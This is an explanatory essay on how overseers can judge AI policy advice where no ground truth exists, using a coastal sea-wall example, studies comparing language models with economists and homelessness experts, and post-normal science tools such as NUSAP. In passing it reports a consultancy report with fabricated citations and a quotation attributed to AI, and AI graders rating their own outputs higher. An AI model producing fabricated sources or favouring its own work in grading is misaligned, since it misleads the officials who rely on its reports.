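# Overseeing AI advice on policy questions that have no ground truth

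## Why can some policy advice never be marked right or wrong?

Governments and other public bodies have begun asking AI systems for policy advice. Pozniak and Sania (2026) report in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that interest is growing in using large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for analysis, planning and decision support in military and diplomatic work. An AI adviser is an AI system that someone asks to analyse a policy question or recommend what to do about it. The overseer is the person or body that judges the adviser's work and decides how far to rely on it.

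The overseer's job is fairly simple when there is a ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of the adviser that the overseer can check the advice against. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather can be checked by tomorrow night. Researchers who test AI systems usually gather known correct answers beforehand, called an answer key. There may be no answer key for a contested policy question, where informed people disagree about the facts, the values or the definition of the problem.

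An imaginary coastal town has an ageing sea wall. Its council asks an AI adviser whether to raise the wall or move the most exposed homes inland, and the adviser recommends moving the homes, which planners call managed retreat. Real towns face this choice too. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in March 2026 that England's Environment Agency expects some communities on the soft, sandy east coast to move back from the shore. Hemsby, a village on that coast, had just lost almost ten metres of land to erosion in a spell of bad weather.

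### Five reasons for a missing ground truth

The simplest reason is delay. The council has to decide this year, but the results of a wall or a relocation take decades to appear. *Improving economic assessment and decision-making for managed retreat through CBA+* (Cross, Doberstein and Lueck, 2025) reviews 128 studies and reports on retreat and on the economic tools planners use to assess it. One projection it cites is a likely sea-level rise of up to 1.1 metres by 2100. By then it may well be clear whether the advice was right, but that will be too late to help the council decide how far to trust its adviser.

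Waiting does nothing about the second reason, which is that the town can follow only one course. The statistician Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Let $u$ be the town, $t$ the retreat and $c$ the higher wall, and let $Y$ be the town's total losses over fifty years. The effect of retreating instead of building is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

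If the town retreats, people can eventually observe $Y_t(u)$, but never $Y_c(u)$ or the difference between the two. Holland described two partial solutions. A scientist may assume that the unit behaves the same from one trial to the next, as we do with a light switch. Or a statistician may expose some units to $t$ and others to $c$ and estimate the average effect. Both depend on assumptions that nobody can test directly, and neither helps the town much. It cannot retreat, put everything back and then try the wall. Even if someone had run an experiment on a hundred other towns, the average effect would not show what the wall would have done in this one.

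Now suppose we knew exactly what would happen under both options. The wall would keep a seafront neighbourhood together for forty years but leave the next generation a larger bill. Retreat would break up the neighbourhood now but spare the next generation that bill. Two residents could agree on all of this and still choose differently, because they weigh the outcomes differently. Cross and colleagues note that intangible losses, such as attachment to a place and community cohesion, often count for more in retreat than in other forms of climate adaptation.

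People may also disagree about what the problem is. Cross and colleagues call the lack of agreement on what counts as successful retreat a fundamental challenge for decision-makers, and Pozniak and Sania describe defining success as "partly a political act". Early programmes mostly measured success by technical, managerial and compensation targets; later ones have added fairness, community empowerment and ecosystem restoration. Buyout schemes typically pay property owners and offer renters little or nothing, so a scheme can succeed as flood protection but fail as housing policy. An adviser that ranks the options by property damage avoided has already taken a side in this dispute.

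The last reason is concealment. Pozniak and Sania point out that states keep some of their preferences private and deliberately misrepresent others, so the parties to a negotiation hide the facts an evaluator would rely on. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the town, where homeowners who expect a buyout have a motive to overstate the price at which they would leave, and a ministry may keep quiet about how much it is willing to pay. In these cases somebody knows the answer, but the overseer may find out only when an archive opens or a negotiation ends.

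### Wicked problems

The planners Rittel and Webber (1973) described most of these difficulties in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, arguing that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". They wrote that science developed around "tame" problems, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, where the solver knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. They called social problems "wicked", meaning hard to pin down rather than morally bad.

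"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" lists ten properties of wicked problems, and several help explain why advice on them can't be marked right or wrong. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, so there is no agreed question to check an answer against. Its solutions are good or bad rather than true or false. There is no immediate or final test of a solution, because its consequences continue after any evaluation ends. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, so nobody can certify that the adviser considered the best one. Finally, each problem is essentially unique and each attempt has effects that people cannot undo, so an adviser cannot build up a record of repeated trials as a weather forecaster can.

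Few problems have all ten properties on a strict reading, and many ordinary ones have three or four. Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the concept altogether. They argue that difficulty comes in degrees and is mainly a matter of political distance, meaning how far apart the people asking the question are in their ideas, interests and institutions. Practitioners cope by opening some sub-questions and closing others until they have partial answers they can act on. This account is a better guide for an overseer than the word "wicked", which encourages people to treat a whole problem as uncheckable. But political distance cannot explain all of the difficulty, because councillors who agreed on everything would still be unable to observe what the wall they had not built would have done.

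### What the sea-wall advice contains

The adviser's report to the council is a bundle of claims, and they differ in how far anyone can mark them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable now | Raising the wall would cost £40 million | Contractors' quotes and a second engineer's estimate |
| Settled by time | A flood over the present wall has a 1% chance each year | Long records of tides and floods |
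| Never observable | The town would have lost more behind a higher wall | Nothing directly; similar towns offer indirect evidence |
| Value weight | Losses to future residents count almost as much as losses to present ones | No measurement; somebody with authority has to choose |
| Framing | The options are a higher wall or retreat | No measurement, though a critic can point to a missing option |

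The second row is weaker than it looks. Suppose the adviser puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1% and a rival engineer puts it at 2%, and that the true rate is constant and years are independent. If the adviser is right, the chance of thirty years without a flood is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. If the engineer is right, it is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. Thirty years without a flood would therefore favour the adviser only slightly. Records of smaller surges give some evidence sooner, but a rising sea changes the rate while people are trying to measure it.

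Calculations that look like plain arithmetic can include value weights. Economists convert future losses into present money with a discount rate, the percentage by which a pound counts for less with each year of delay. Flood damage of £10 million fifty years from now is worth about £6.1 million today at a rate of 1%, and about £0.9 million at 5%. The same flood, with the same probability, therefore counts about seven times as much at the lower rate. Cross and colleagues explain that this choice especially affects retreat, because retreat removes the risk permanently and costs little or nothing to maintain, so its benefits continue far into the future. Evidence about markets and growth can inform the rate, but market prices cannot determine how much the council owes to people who do not yet live in the town.

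A resident might question the framing by asking why the adviser left out restoring the dunes, raising individual houses on stilts or retreating in stages as the sea advances. A report that compares only two of a council's five options can mislead the council even if it contains no errors.

Splitting the advice this way lets an overseer check more of it than one might expect from the question as a whole. Pozniak and Sania recommend something similar for foreign policy. They would break the work into bounded tasks that evaluators can test and let people combine the results, which still takes judgement. Central Coast Council's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Wamberal Terminal Coastal Protection Options* (2023) examines a real case of the town's problem, an Australian beach where erosion has damaged property for fifty years. Its analysts tried to resolve many of the assumptions and uncertainties, but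 still concluded that the choice would probably depend on "several other considerations which are not addressed in a CBA [cost-benefit analysis]".

### Is there ever a ground truth, or always one?

Some policy questions do have a ground truth. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare an official who faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance with one who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, and so faces Holland's problem. The second needs only a forecast, which anyone can check whatever the official decides, because the umbrella has no effect on the rain. The town also faces questions of this second kind. Whether to close the seafront road tonight depends on the height of the tide, which will be the same with the road open or shut.

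The umbrella decision still involves a value judgement, as a defender of the strong thesis could reply, because someone must decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. But where nobody disputes how to weigh the two, good advice is mostly a good forecast, which the overseer can mark. An authority can also try some policies on many similar units at once. A ministry that randomly assigns a new arithmetic course to half of two hundred schools can estimate the course's average effect, even though it will never learn what the course did for a particular child.

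The opposite view is that policy disagreements are ultimately factual, so enough evidence would resolve them. Friedman (1966) came close to this view in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953. He judged that disinterested citizens in the West differed over economic policy mostly because they predicted different consequences, and only secondarily because they held different basic values. He presented this judgment as an empirical claim that evidence could overturn. In his example, the minimum wage, he thought both sides wanted a living wage for all but disagreed about whether a legal minimum would reduce poverty or increase it by destroying jobs.

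For *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998), Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba surveyed specialists at 40 leading American research universities in 1996, and 65 labour economists and 69 public-finance economists replied. The respondents rated policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour), estimated the relevant economic quantities and answered questions about their values. Only one of 13 proposals, a higher petrol tax, produced a strong consensus. On the typical proposal, the ratings were about as dispersed as if they had been spread evenly along the scale. The economists' positions were usually more closely related to their values than to their estimates.

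The minimum wage, Friedman's own example, is evidence against his view. The median labour economist thought a 10% rise would cut teenage employment by about 1%, in line with the published research. Yet labour economists' support for a rise averaged 53 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 30 points.

This is good evidence against the claim that disagreement is nearly all factual, at least among academic economists in the United States in the 1990s. It does less to separate facts from values. A correlation cannot show whether people who favour redistribution drift towards the estimates that suit them, a temptation Friedman described, and the questionnaire may have left out the predictions that mattered most to the respondents. No survey could remove a further difficulty. Friedman wrote that progress in economics could in principle eliminate differences of prediction, but the question of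 what the town would have lost behind a higher wall will stay open even though it is entirely factual.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and experts who disagree

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they cannot write down the rule they use. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgement is also systematically flawed. The paper focuses on research tasks, such as working out what a set of experiments implies, and gives the example of nineteenth-century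 physicists, who widely accepted a light-carrying aether that did not exist.

Experts can disagree about a question that has a knowable answer, and they can agree about one that nobody could settle. Physicists largely agreed about the aether, and later work could show that they were wrong. Labour economists disagreed about how many jobs a minimum wage eliminates, although that question has an answer that better data could bring closer. In the town, every engineer might agree on what a higher wall would have done, but nobody could check their answer against the event. An overseer who treats expert disagreement as the sign of a missing ground truth will give up on some questions too early and feel safe about others without good reason.

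The Institute's category fits only part of the town's problem. A judgement can be systematically flawed only if there is a standard it falls short of. The flood estimate has such a standard, even if nobody can apply it yet. But people disagree about the standard for weighing future residents against present ones, so an adviser whose weighting differs from the council's has not made the same kind of error as one who gets the flood estimate wrong. Post-normal science, an approach to science for policy that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed in the 1990s, deals with disputes of this sort when the facts are uncertain and decisions are pressing.

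AI researchers have concentrated on the other half of the difficulty, an adviser that knows more than its overseer. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Most of these methods try to break a question that the overseer cannot answer into smaller ones that the overseer can. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current versions of these methods assume that one person can give a clear and correct judgement on each smaller question. That assumption holds for questions about the cost of the wall but not for questions about the claims of future residents.

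## How good is AI advice where experts disagree?

In the cases that governments have documented, officials mostly use AI for the work that comes before a recommendation. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists this work as collecting material, interpreting it, pulling it together and drafting. Staff at Australia's Department of Social Services use AI tools to summarise documents and transcripts of parliamentary hearings, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*, a web page that follows the department's public statements on AI. An analyst in the UK's Government Analysis Function built a system that scans world news for policies Britain might borrow, and thinks its output still needs expert review before policymakers see it. Irish civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers for the press or members of parliament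 (TDs), according to Hosford's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026).

Preparatory work can still influence the advice. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, used a model in four different ways to analyse 63 United Nations texts. They found no technical criterion for choosing among them, and argue that the choice is a governance decision because it shapes the evidence a government acts on. Some departments do not know how often their staff make that choice. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce.

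Checking can fail even where a ground truth exists. In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte completed a report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. According to Paoli (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. CFO Dive, a trade news site, attributed the errors to AI and reported that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 on a contract worth about A$440,000. The errors came to light because a welfare academic noticed them and a journalist wrote to the department. In its letter of apology, which does not mention AI, Deloitte (2025) admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

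The department said that the substance of the review still stood. Anyone can find out in minutes that a cited paper does not exist, but judging whether the conclusions hold without it takes much more knowledge. To measure how sound the conclusions are on contested policy questions, researchers have compared the advice with substitutes for ground truth.

### Marking models against economists

The most detailed study compares AI models' answers with economists' votes. Since 2011 the Clark Center Forum, formerly the IGM Economic Experts Panel, has asked prominent academic economists whether they agree with short propositions about policy. Each economist picks one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and rates their confidence from 1 to 10. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 propositions. They put the same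 propositions to 15 models, telling each to answer as an expert academic economist. The prompt gave no hint of what the asker wanted to hear, so the test could not detect flattery. An answer counted as a match if it was the economists' most common vote.

| Developer | Exact matches with the commonest vote | Mean confidence of one recent model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 61%, GPT-5.1 58%, GPT-5.2 64% | GPT-5.2: 6.7 |
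| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro 58%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 65%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 8.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 57%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 59% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 6.5 |
| xAI | Grok 3 59%, Grok 4 59%, Grok 4.1 45% | Grok 4.1: 8.4 |
| DeepSeek | R1 56%, V3 Chat 55%, Reasoner 52% | Reasoner: 7.3 |

When the models missed the panel's most common answer, they were usually close. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was within one step of it 97% of the time. The economists themselves gave the most common answer only 52% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models predicted it more often than a typical panel member gave it.

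The score measures only how well a model predicts the panel's view. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that if 40% of the economists choose "agree" and the rest split among the other answers, "agree" counts as correct even though no one has shown that it is true. In the nineteenth century, when most physicists accepted the aether, a test built this way would have marked its existence as the correct answer.

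The models' match rates were lower on propositions from after 2019. Those propositions were more often contested, and the models did worse on contested questions. Gürdal and Torul related the models' average error on each proposition to its year, then added two measures of disagreement: the spread of the economists' votes and the share who answered "uncertain". The yearly trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant. Disagreement among the economists therefore seems to explain the decline better than a lack of training data on recent questions.

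Some of that result probably comes from how the answers were marked. If the panel splits 40% "agree", 35% "uncertain" and 25% "disagree", a small shift in votes could change the most common answer, and a flawless adviser could easily miss it. The decline therefore cannot show that the models reason worse about contested questions. However, an overseer can infer little about performance on disputed questions from a good average score, because that score depends heavily on settled ones. The statistical fit is also weak. The year alone explained 0.4% of the variation in error, and adding the measures of disagreement raised this only to 8.8%.

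The 15 models' stated confidence averaged 7.47 out of 10, compared with 5.78 for the economists. Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers would match. No model's average confidence differed by more than 0.57 points between its matches and its misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its confidence noticeably on questions that divided the economists, but Grok 4.1 hardly did.

Despite the charge of overconfidence, 13 of the 15 models did better than the economists on a standard measure of calibration, which compares stated confidence with the rate of matches. This is partly because the most confident economists often held minority views, and the measure treats a confident dissenter as badly calibrated even if the dissenter is right.

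The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1% of cases, compared with 13.1% for economists, so an official who reads "agree" from a model cannot tell whether it means near-certainty or a mild preference. Gürdal and Torul suspect that developers' training pushes the models towards neutral-sounding answers. They compared each model's written reasons with five sample justifications, one for each possible answer, and estimated that about 22% of the reasoning fitted "strongly agree". This estimate is weaker evidence than the vote counts because Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, wrote the sample justifications. Answers inferred from the reasons also matched the economists' answers only 28% to 38% of the time, so the method may be quite noisy.

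The votes also leaned slightly towards market-oriented economists. On the same proposition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to vote with an economist from Chicago or the Hoover Institution than with one from outside the leading schools in the comparison. The gap was 1.9 points for economists at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, whom the study classes as more interventionist. Ten of the 15 models leaned the same way, though GPT-5.2 showed essentially no difference.

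The models' written reasons leaned in the opposite direction. Gürdal and Torul had Claude imitate several well-known economists, including the market-oriented John Cochrane and the more interventionist Daron Acemoglu. On the 346 propositions where the two imitations clearly disagreed, the reasoning of 14 models was closer to the imitation of Acemoglu. Because this lean is small and reverses when researchers measure it differently, an overseer has no good reason to adjust the advice in either direction. Measuring it is also no substitute for testing political even-handedness directly.

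Developers have since released stronger models, and most of the 15 ran without their optional extended reasoning, so the match rates are out of date as a measure of ability. A rerun might not settle much. A better model might match the panel's most common vote more often because it understands economics better, or less often because it is right where the panel is wrong, so a change in the match rate would not show whether the models had improved.

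### Homelessness policy and its two experts per city

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, gave experts a question with no official answer and told them it had none. They prepared 170 dilemmas for a charity working on homelessness, each with four policy options. Forty were set in each of Barcelona, Johannesburg, South Bend (Indiana) and Macau, and ten had no set location. Six models chose and ranked the options: Granite 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1.

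The human comparison is much smaller. Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the options in ten local dilemmas. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 picked the same top option as an expert, and how often the two experts agreed with each other. Choosing at random would produce 25% agreement.

| City | GPT-4.1 and an expert | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% |
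| South Bend | 50% | 20% |

This is weak evidence that the model performs at the level of an expert, because the people it was compared with rarely agreed with each other. The 20% in South Bend means that two people agreed on two dilemmas out of ten. The model also compares less well on the complete rankings in Johannesburg, where the experts' rankings had a correlation of 0.50 with each other and an average of 0.28 with GPT-4.1's.

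The disagreements also had a pattern, which an agreement rate doesn't show. GPT-4.1 tended to favour immediate physical safety, while the experts more often chose options that would build people's skills, their say in decisions or their ties to others. In a South Bend dilemma about people living in vehicles, GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park and the expert chose grants to help them move into stable rooms. This looks like a difference in how to weigh outcomes, so an overseer might want to know about it even if nobody can call it an error.

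GPT-4.1 had also written nearly all of the dilemmas and their options, which researchers and experts then reviewed. Le Coz and colleagues argue that this is not circular, because ranking options is a different task from writing them. That is a fair defence of the rankings, but the experts still had to choose from a list written mostly by the model. A council has the same problem when it asks an AI adviser to list its options, however carefully it then votes on them.

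The study also tried a second stand-in, a computer simulation of 80 people over two months. For three Barcelona dilemmas in which GPT-4.1 and the expert had disagreed, the model's choices met the simulated homeless people's needs slightly better. In one, the average score for belonging rose by 0.021 under the model's policy and fell by 0.036 under the expert's. However, the simulation used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to predict how each policy would change people's behaviour, so the result depends on one model's predictions about another model's advice. Two months may also be too short for training or community projects to produce benefits.

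*Street-Level AI* (2025) instead used past practice as its standard. It tested whether models could decide which homeless people should get help first. The models' rankings had little or even negative correlation with official scoring systems, and they were poor predictors of who had received services. These mismatches are hard to interpret because past allocations may have been unfair. The models also decided inconsistently when cases lacked explicit information about risk, which is more worrying because it is a fault on any view of who deserves help.

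### Does a second model help?

An overseer who doubts one AI adviser might ask another. On the economics propositions, two models gave the same answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 39% for two economists. On the most contested third of the propositions, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different developers agreed almost as often as models from the same one. Agreement among five models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five economists, because the models may share the same mistake.

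Models differ more when asked what matters in a policy. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a rubric that scores AI policies on five aims: national security, safety, civil and human rights, competition, and economic resilience. Their *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026) reports how commercial models applied the rubric to 91 policies and then another 883 documents. Grok put more than 70% of its weight on a single aim per bill, while ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to recognise that a policy had several aims. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved more like Grok.

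One of the documents was the Biden administration's since-revoked rule on which countries could buy advanced American AI. All three American models identified it as a national security measure. When the researchers supplied a detailed checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also noted its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

The benchmark was a model that Carvão and colleagues had calibrated to their own rubric. They acknowledge this and write that no framework for policy analysis can be free of values. The study therefore cannot establish which vendor is right. If a bill really has one overriding purpose, a score that puts most of the weight on that purpose is the better reading. They also warn that prompts, settings and software updates could all contribute to the differences. They advise agencies to record which model and version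 they used, how they prompted it and how they checked it.

The homelessness study falls between these two results. Apart from the small Granite model, its models chose the same top option about 70% to 80% of the time, but their full rankings agreed much less, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.65. Models seem to agree most on which option to recommend and least on how much weight to give each aim. If so, a second model is a poor check on a recommendation but may still help find an aim that the first one neglected.

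### Marking the document

Other researchers have asked narrower questions about the text an adviser uses or writes. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, tested whether AI systems could judge how faithful a claim was to a published report. It used six categories of truthfulness instead of two, to separate problems such as unsupported assertions and partial inaccuracies. The systems, all tested in baseline configurations, were right 48% to 54% of the time.

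This is the closest any of these studies comes to a ground truth, because anyone can check the summary against the report. The result matters because officials already use AI to summarise reports, although the researchers call their testing preliminary and suggest trying newer reasoning models. Checking a summary against its source doesn't reveal mistakes in the source itself. A model could have summarised the first version of Deloitte's report accurately and still passed its fabricated quotation on to a minister.

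*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) compared AI-written recommendations with those that human authors had made in real reports. The AI-written recommendations shared little wording with the originals, but AI graders rated their factual consistency as good. This comparison penalises a model for making a sensible proposal that the human authors missed. In addition, the graders based on GPT-4 and on a Cohere model gave higher scores to their own outputs.

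Human graders can judge whether a document would be useful in practice. Safaei and Longo (2024), in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, had retired senior public servants rate briefing notes, the short documents that prepare a decision-maker to act. The notes came from an AI system, from people, or from an AI system with a human editor. The researchers told only one of the two panels that AI was involved. The AI system could not produce useful notes on its own, though the officials' comments suggested that its drafts might help human analysts.

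That finding is now mostly of historical interest, because models write far better than they did then. But the method has a limitation that better models will not remove. A former official can recognise a clear, relevant and well-organised note, but cannot tell from reading it whether the recommended policy would work. As models become more fluent, they earn high usefulness ratings more easily, and those ratings become weaker evidence of good analysis. Safaei and Longo also gave their panels a rubric, which fixes in advance what counts as good. *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), on social security in China, avoids fixing the criteria by having experts rank human and AI recommendations, presented in random order, and explain their reasons.

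Even careful graders may measure different things. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, describe two cases from their own work in which plausible or high-scoring outputs could depart from the reasoning the task required, and human evaluators could disagree with each other. Two cases cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that averaging the graders' scores may hide a disagreement that the overseer needs to see.

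### Foreign policy, where there are hardly any tests

Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research published between 2018 and April 2026 for evaluations of AI in foreign policy. They found 12 papers. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, on subjects such as the risk that models escalate a crisis, models' bias in territorial disputes and how models differ from human experts in war games. The other seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization.

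A game has a rule for deciding who won, which foreign policy lacks, but it leaves out much of what diplomats care about. Pozniak and Sania point out that simulations rarely measure whether an agreement lasts, and that how negotiators reach a deal can matter as much as its terms. For example, a model could win the board game Diplomacy through a betrayal that would ruin a real foreign ministry's reputation for years.

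The true number of evaluations is probably higher than 12, because the search covered only titles and abstracts, and governments may run classified tests. But classified tests do not help the public or outside researchers judge the advice. Pozniak and Sania want designers of future tests to state which parts of a task evaluators can mark directly, which parts need expert judgement and which the test should leave unresolved. They also want researchers to compare people working alone, models working alone and the two together, since an official deciding whether to use an AI adviser needs to know how it compares with the process it would replace.

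## What can be judged when the answer cannot?

Comparing an AI adviser with economists or retired officials shows how closely its answers resemble theirs. An overseer can also examine the advice itself by asking where each number came from and which assumptions the recommendation depends on. Post-normal science, Funtowicz and Ravetz's approach to science for policy, explains why this is worth doing even when nobody can check the conclusion. It has led to two practical tools, a notation for numbers called NUSAP and a checklist for mathematical models called sensitivity auditing.

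Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, argued that people had neglected the skill of managing uncertainty, partly because they assumed that mathematical language was precise and scientific claims were correct. In *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993) described the problems where this neglect does most harm, those in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". They called the science these problems need "post-normal", in contrast to what the historian Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", routine puzzle-solving within an accepted framework. One of their examples was sea-level rise, which they expected to bring increasingly frequent and destructive floods. They thought governments would have to start rebuilding and resettling people long before the science was settled.

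### Uncertainty and stakes

Funtowicz and Ravetz drew a diagram to show which kind of expertise a problem needs. The horizontal axis is "systems uncertainties", which rise as the task shifts from finding a particular fact to managing a complex reality. The vertical axis is "decision stakes", meaning the costs, benefits and value commitments of everyone involved. Two arcs around the corner where both are low divide the diagram into three zones.

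| Zone | Uncertainty | Stakes | Who judges the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science | Technical: standard routines and statistics can handle it | Low, with a simple purpose | Specialists and users |
| Professional consultancy | Methodological: experts must judge how reliable the theories and data are | A client's purposes, which may be complex | Specialists, users and the client |
| Post-normal science | Epistemological or ethical: close to ignorance, or a dispute about what is right | High, with conflicting purposes | Everyone with a stake in the issue |

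A high value on either axis puts a problem in the outer zone, because the boundaries are arcs. If everyone in the coastal town agreed about the flood risk but fought over who should move, the question would still be post-normal.

The outer zone also contains the inner two. Pricing the concrete for a higher wall is still applied science, and choosing a design that will hold is still a matter for an experienced engineer, but the town now decides whether the engineers have answered the right question. Problems can also move inwards as debate clarifies people's positions and prompts new research. Funtowicz and Ravetz cite lead in petrol, where people eventually agreed that the health risk was unacceptable although the evidence was not conclusive.

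### Good enough for what?

Funtowicz and Ravetz (1994) wrote that in post-normal science, people no longer imagine science as delivering truth, and quality becomes the organising principle. Quality here means fitness for a purpose. ECDC, the European Union's disease-control agency, uses that phrase in its summary of Funtowicz's 2025 talk on decisions in public health emergencies.

Suppose the yearly chance of a flood in the town is between 0.5% and 2%. That estimate is good enough for deciding whether to buy pumps if the town would want them at either figure. But if the wall is better at 0.5% and retreat is better at 2%, the same estimate is not enough to choose between them.

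Truth still matters on this view, since a council that needs to know what a building will cost can't use a false figure. Fitness for purpose also doesn't mean telling the client what it wants to hear, because Funtowicz and Ravetz want reviewers to examine the purpose of the work as well as the process, the product and the people who did it. If the council commissions a report to justify its earlier decision to build, the report has a quality problem even if its arithmetic is correct.

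### The case for more reviewers

Funtowicz and Ravetz concluded that specialists should not judge this kind of work alone. They proposed an extended peer community, which adds experts from other disciplines, affected people and other laypeople. Their argument has five steps:

1. Somebody has to check the quality of scientific advice before a decision, because the outcome will come too late to do it.
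2. Review by specialists works fairly well when uncertainty and outside stakes are low. The reviewers know the author's methods and can read between the lines of a report.
3. On a policy problem, quality also depends on things those methods don't cover, such as which local data are relevant, how the author defined the problem and which kind of mistake would be worse.
4. Affected people and experts from other fields know more about some of these things than the specialists do.
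5. Adding them to the review can therefore improve the advice, as well as making the process fairer.

They present this as a continuation of what already happens. Companies that use applied science judge whether it works for them, and clients judge a consultant's service without having the consultant's training.

The third step is hard to deny. A regulator can treat a chemical as safe until someone proves it dangerous, or as dangerous until someone proves it safe, and no experiment can determine which rule to adopt. Funtowicz and Ravetz support the fourth step with the example of Lyme disease, where local people noticed a pattern in symptoms that doctors later recognised as a new illness. In the town, a fisherman might know that the nearest tide gauge stands in a sheltered harbour and misses the worst surges.

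The argument is weakest between its last two steps. Some outsiders know something useful, but a review improves the advice only if it can separate that knowledge from honest mistakes and special pleading. Funtowicz and Ravetz did not measure how often this happens, and they conceded that such groups usually lacked funding, training and sometimes the skill to talk to other parties. They also insisted that their case rests on making science more effective, not on a general wish for more democracy, so a record of lay reviews that made advice worse would count against it.

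### NUSAP: five entries for one number

NUSAP gives reviewers a standard way to describe how good a number is. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, has made it part of its guidance on uncertainty. Here is how the town's adviser might record its flood estimate:

- Numeral: 1.
- Unit: per cent chance per year of a flood over the present wall, at today's sea level.
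- Spread: 0.8 to 1.2.
- Assessment: optimistic, because the sea is rising.
- Pedigree: 2, 3, 3 and 1 on four criteria.

Spread is the margin of error, which an analyst can often calculate. Assessment is an expert's overall verdict on reliability, often a single word such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". Pedigree describes how people produced the number, and so how close it is to guesswork. Experts score pedigree using a matrix that describes what each score means. The matrix below shortens PBL's example, which researchers designed for pollution data.

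| Score | Proxy: is it a measure of the right thing? | Empirical basis | Rigour of the method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Controlled experiments or large direct samples | Best practice in an established field | Independent measurements of the same thing over a long period |
| 3 | Good fit | Field or historical data, or small direct samples | Reliable and common method | Independent measurements of something closely related |
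| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Modelled or indirect data | Acceptable, but with limited agreement | Measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess | Preliminary, of unknown reliability | Weak and very indirect |
| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

Suppose the estimate comes from sixty years of readings at the harbour gauge. The gauge's readings are well correlated with water levels at the sea wall but measure a different place, so the proxy score is 2. The readings are historical field data, which earns a 3. The adviser fitted a standard curve for rare events, a method that coastal engineers commonly use, for another 3. The only check was a handful of old newspaper reports about floods, so validation scores 1. PBL adds up the scores and divides by the highest possible total:

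$$\frac{2+3+3+1}{4 \times 4} = \frac{9}{16} \approx 0.56.$$

The 0.56 is a summary of expert judgements, not the probability that the estimate is right. It also loses information, because an estimate that scored 4, 4, 1 and 0 would get the same 0.56 with quite different weaknesses. The four separate scores are more useful to the council because they show what to fix. For instance, a temporary gauge at the sea wall would improve the proxy.

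Experts may also disagree about the scores. PBL recommends a "kite diagram", which plots the lowest and highest score on each criterion instead of averaging the scores. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) argues that the scores matter less than the discussion people have while agreeing on them.

### How a precise number can be badly founded

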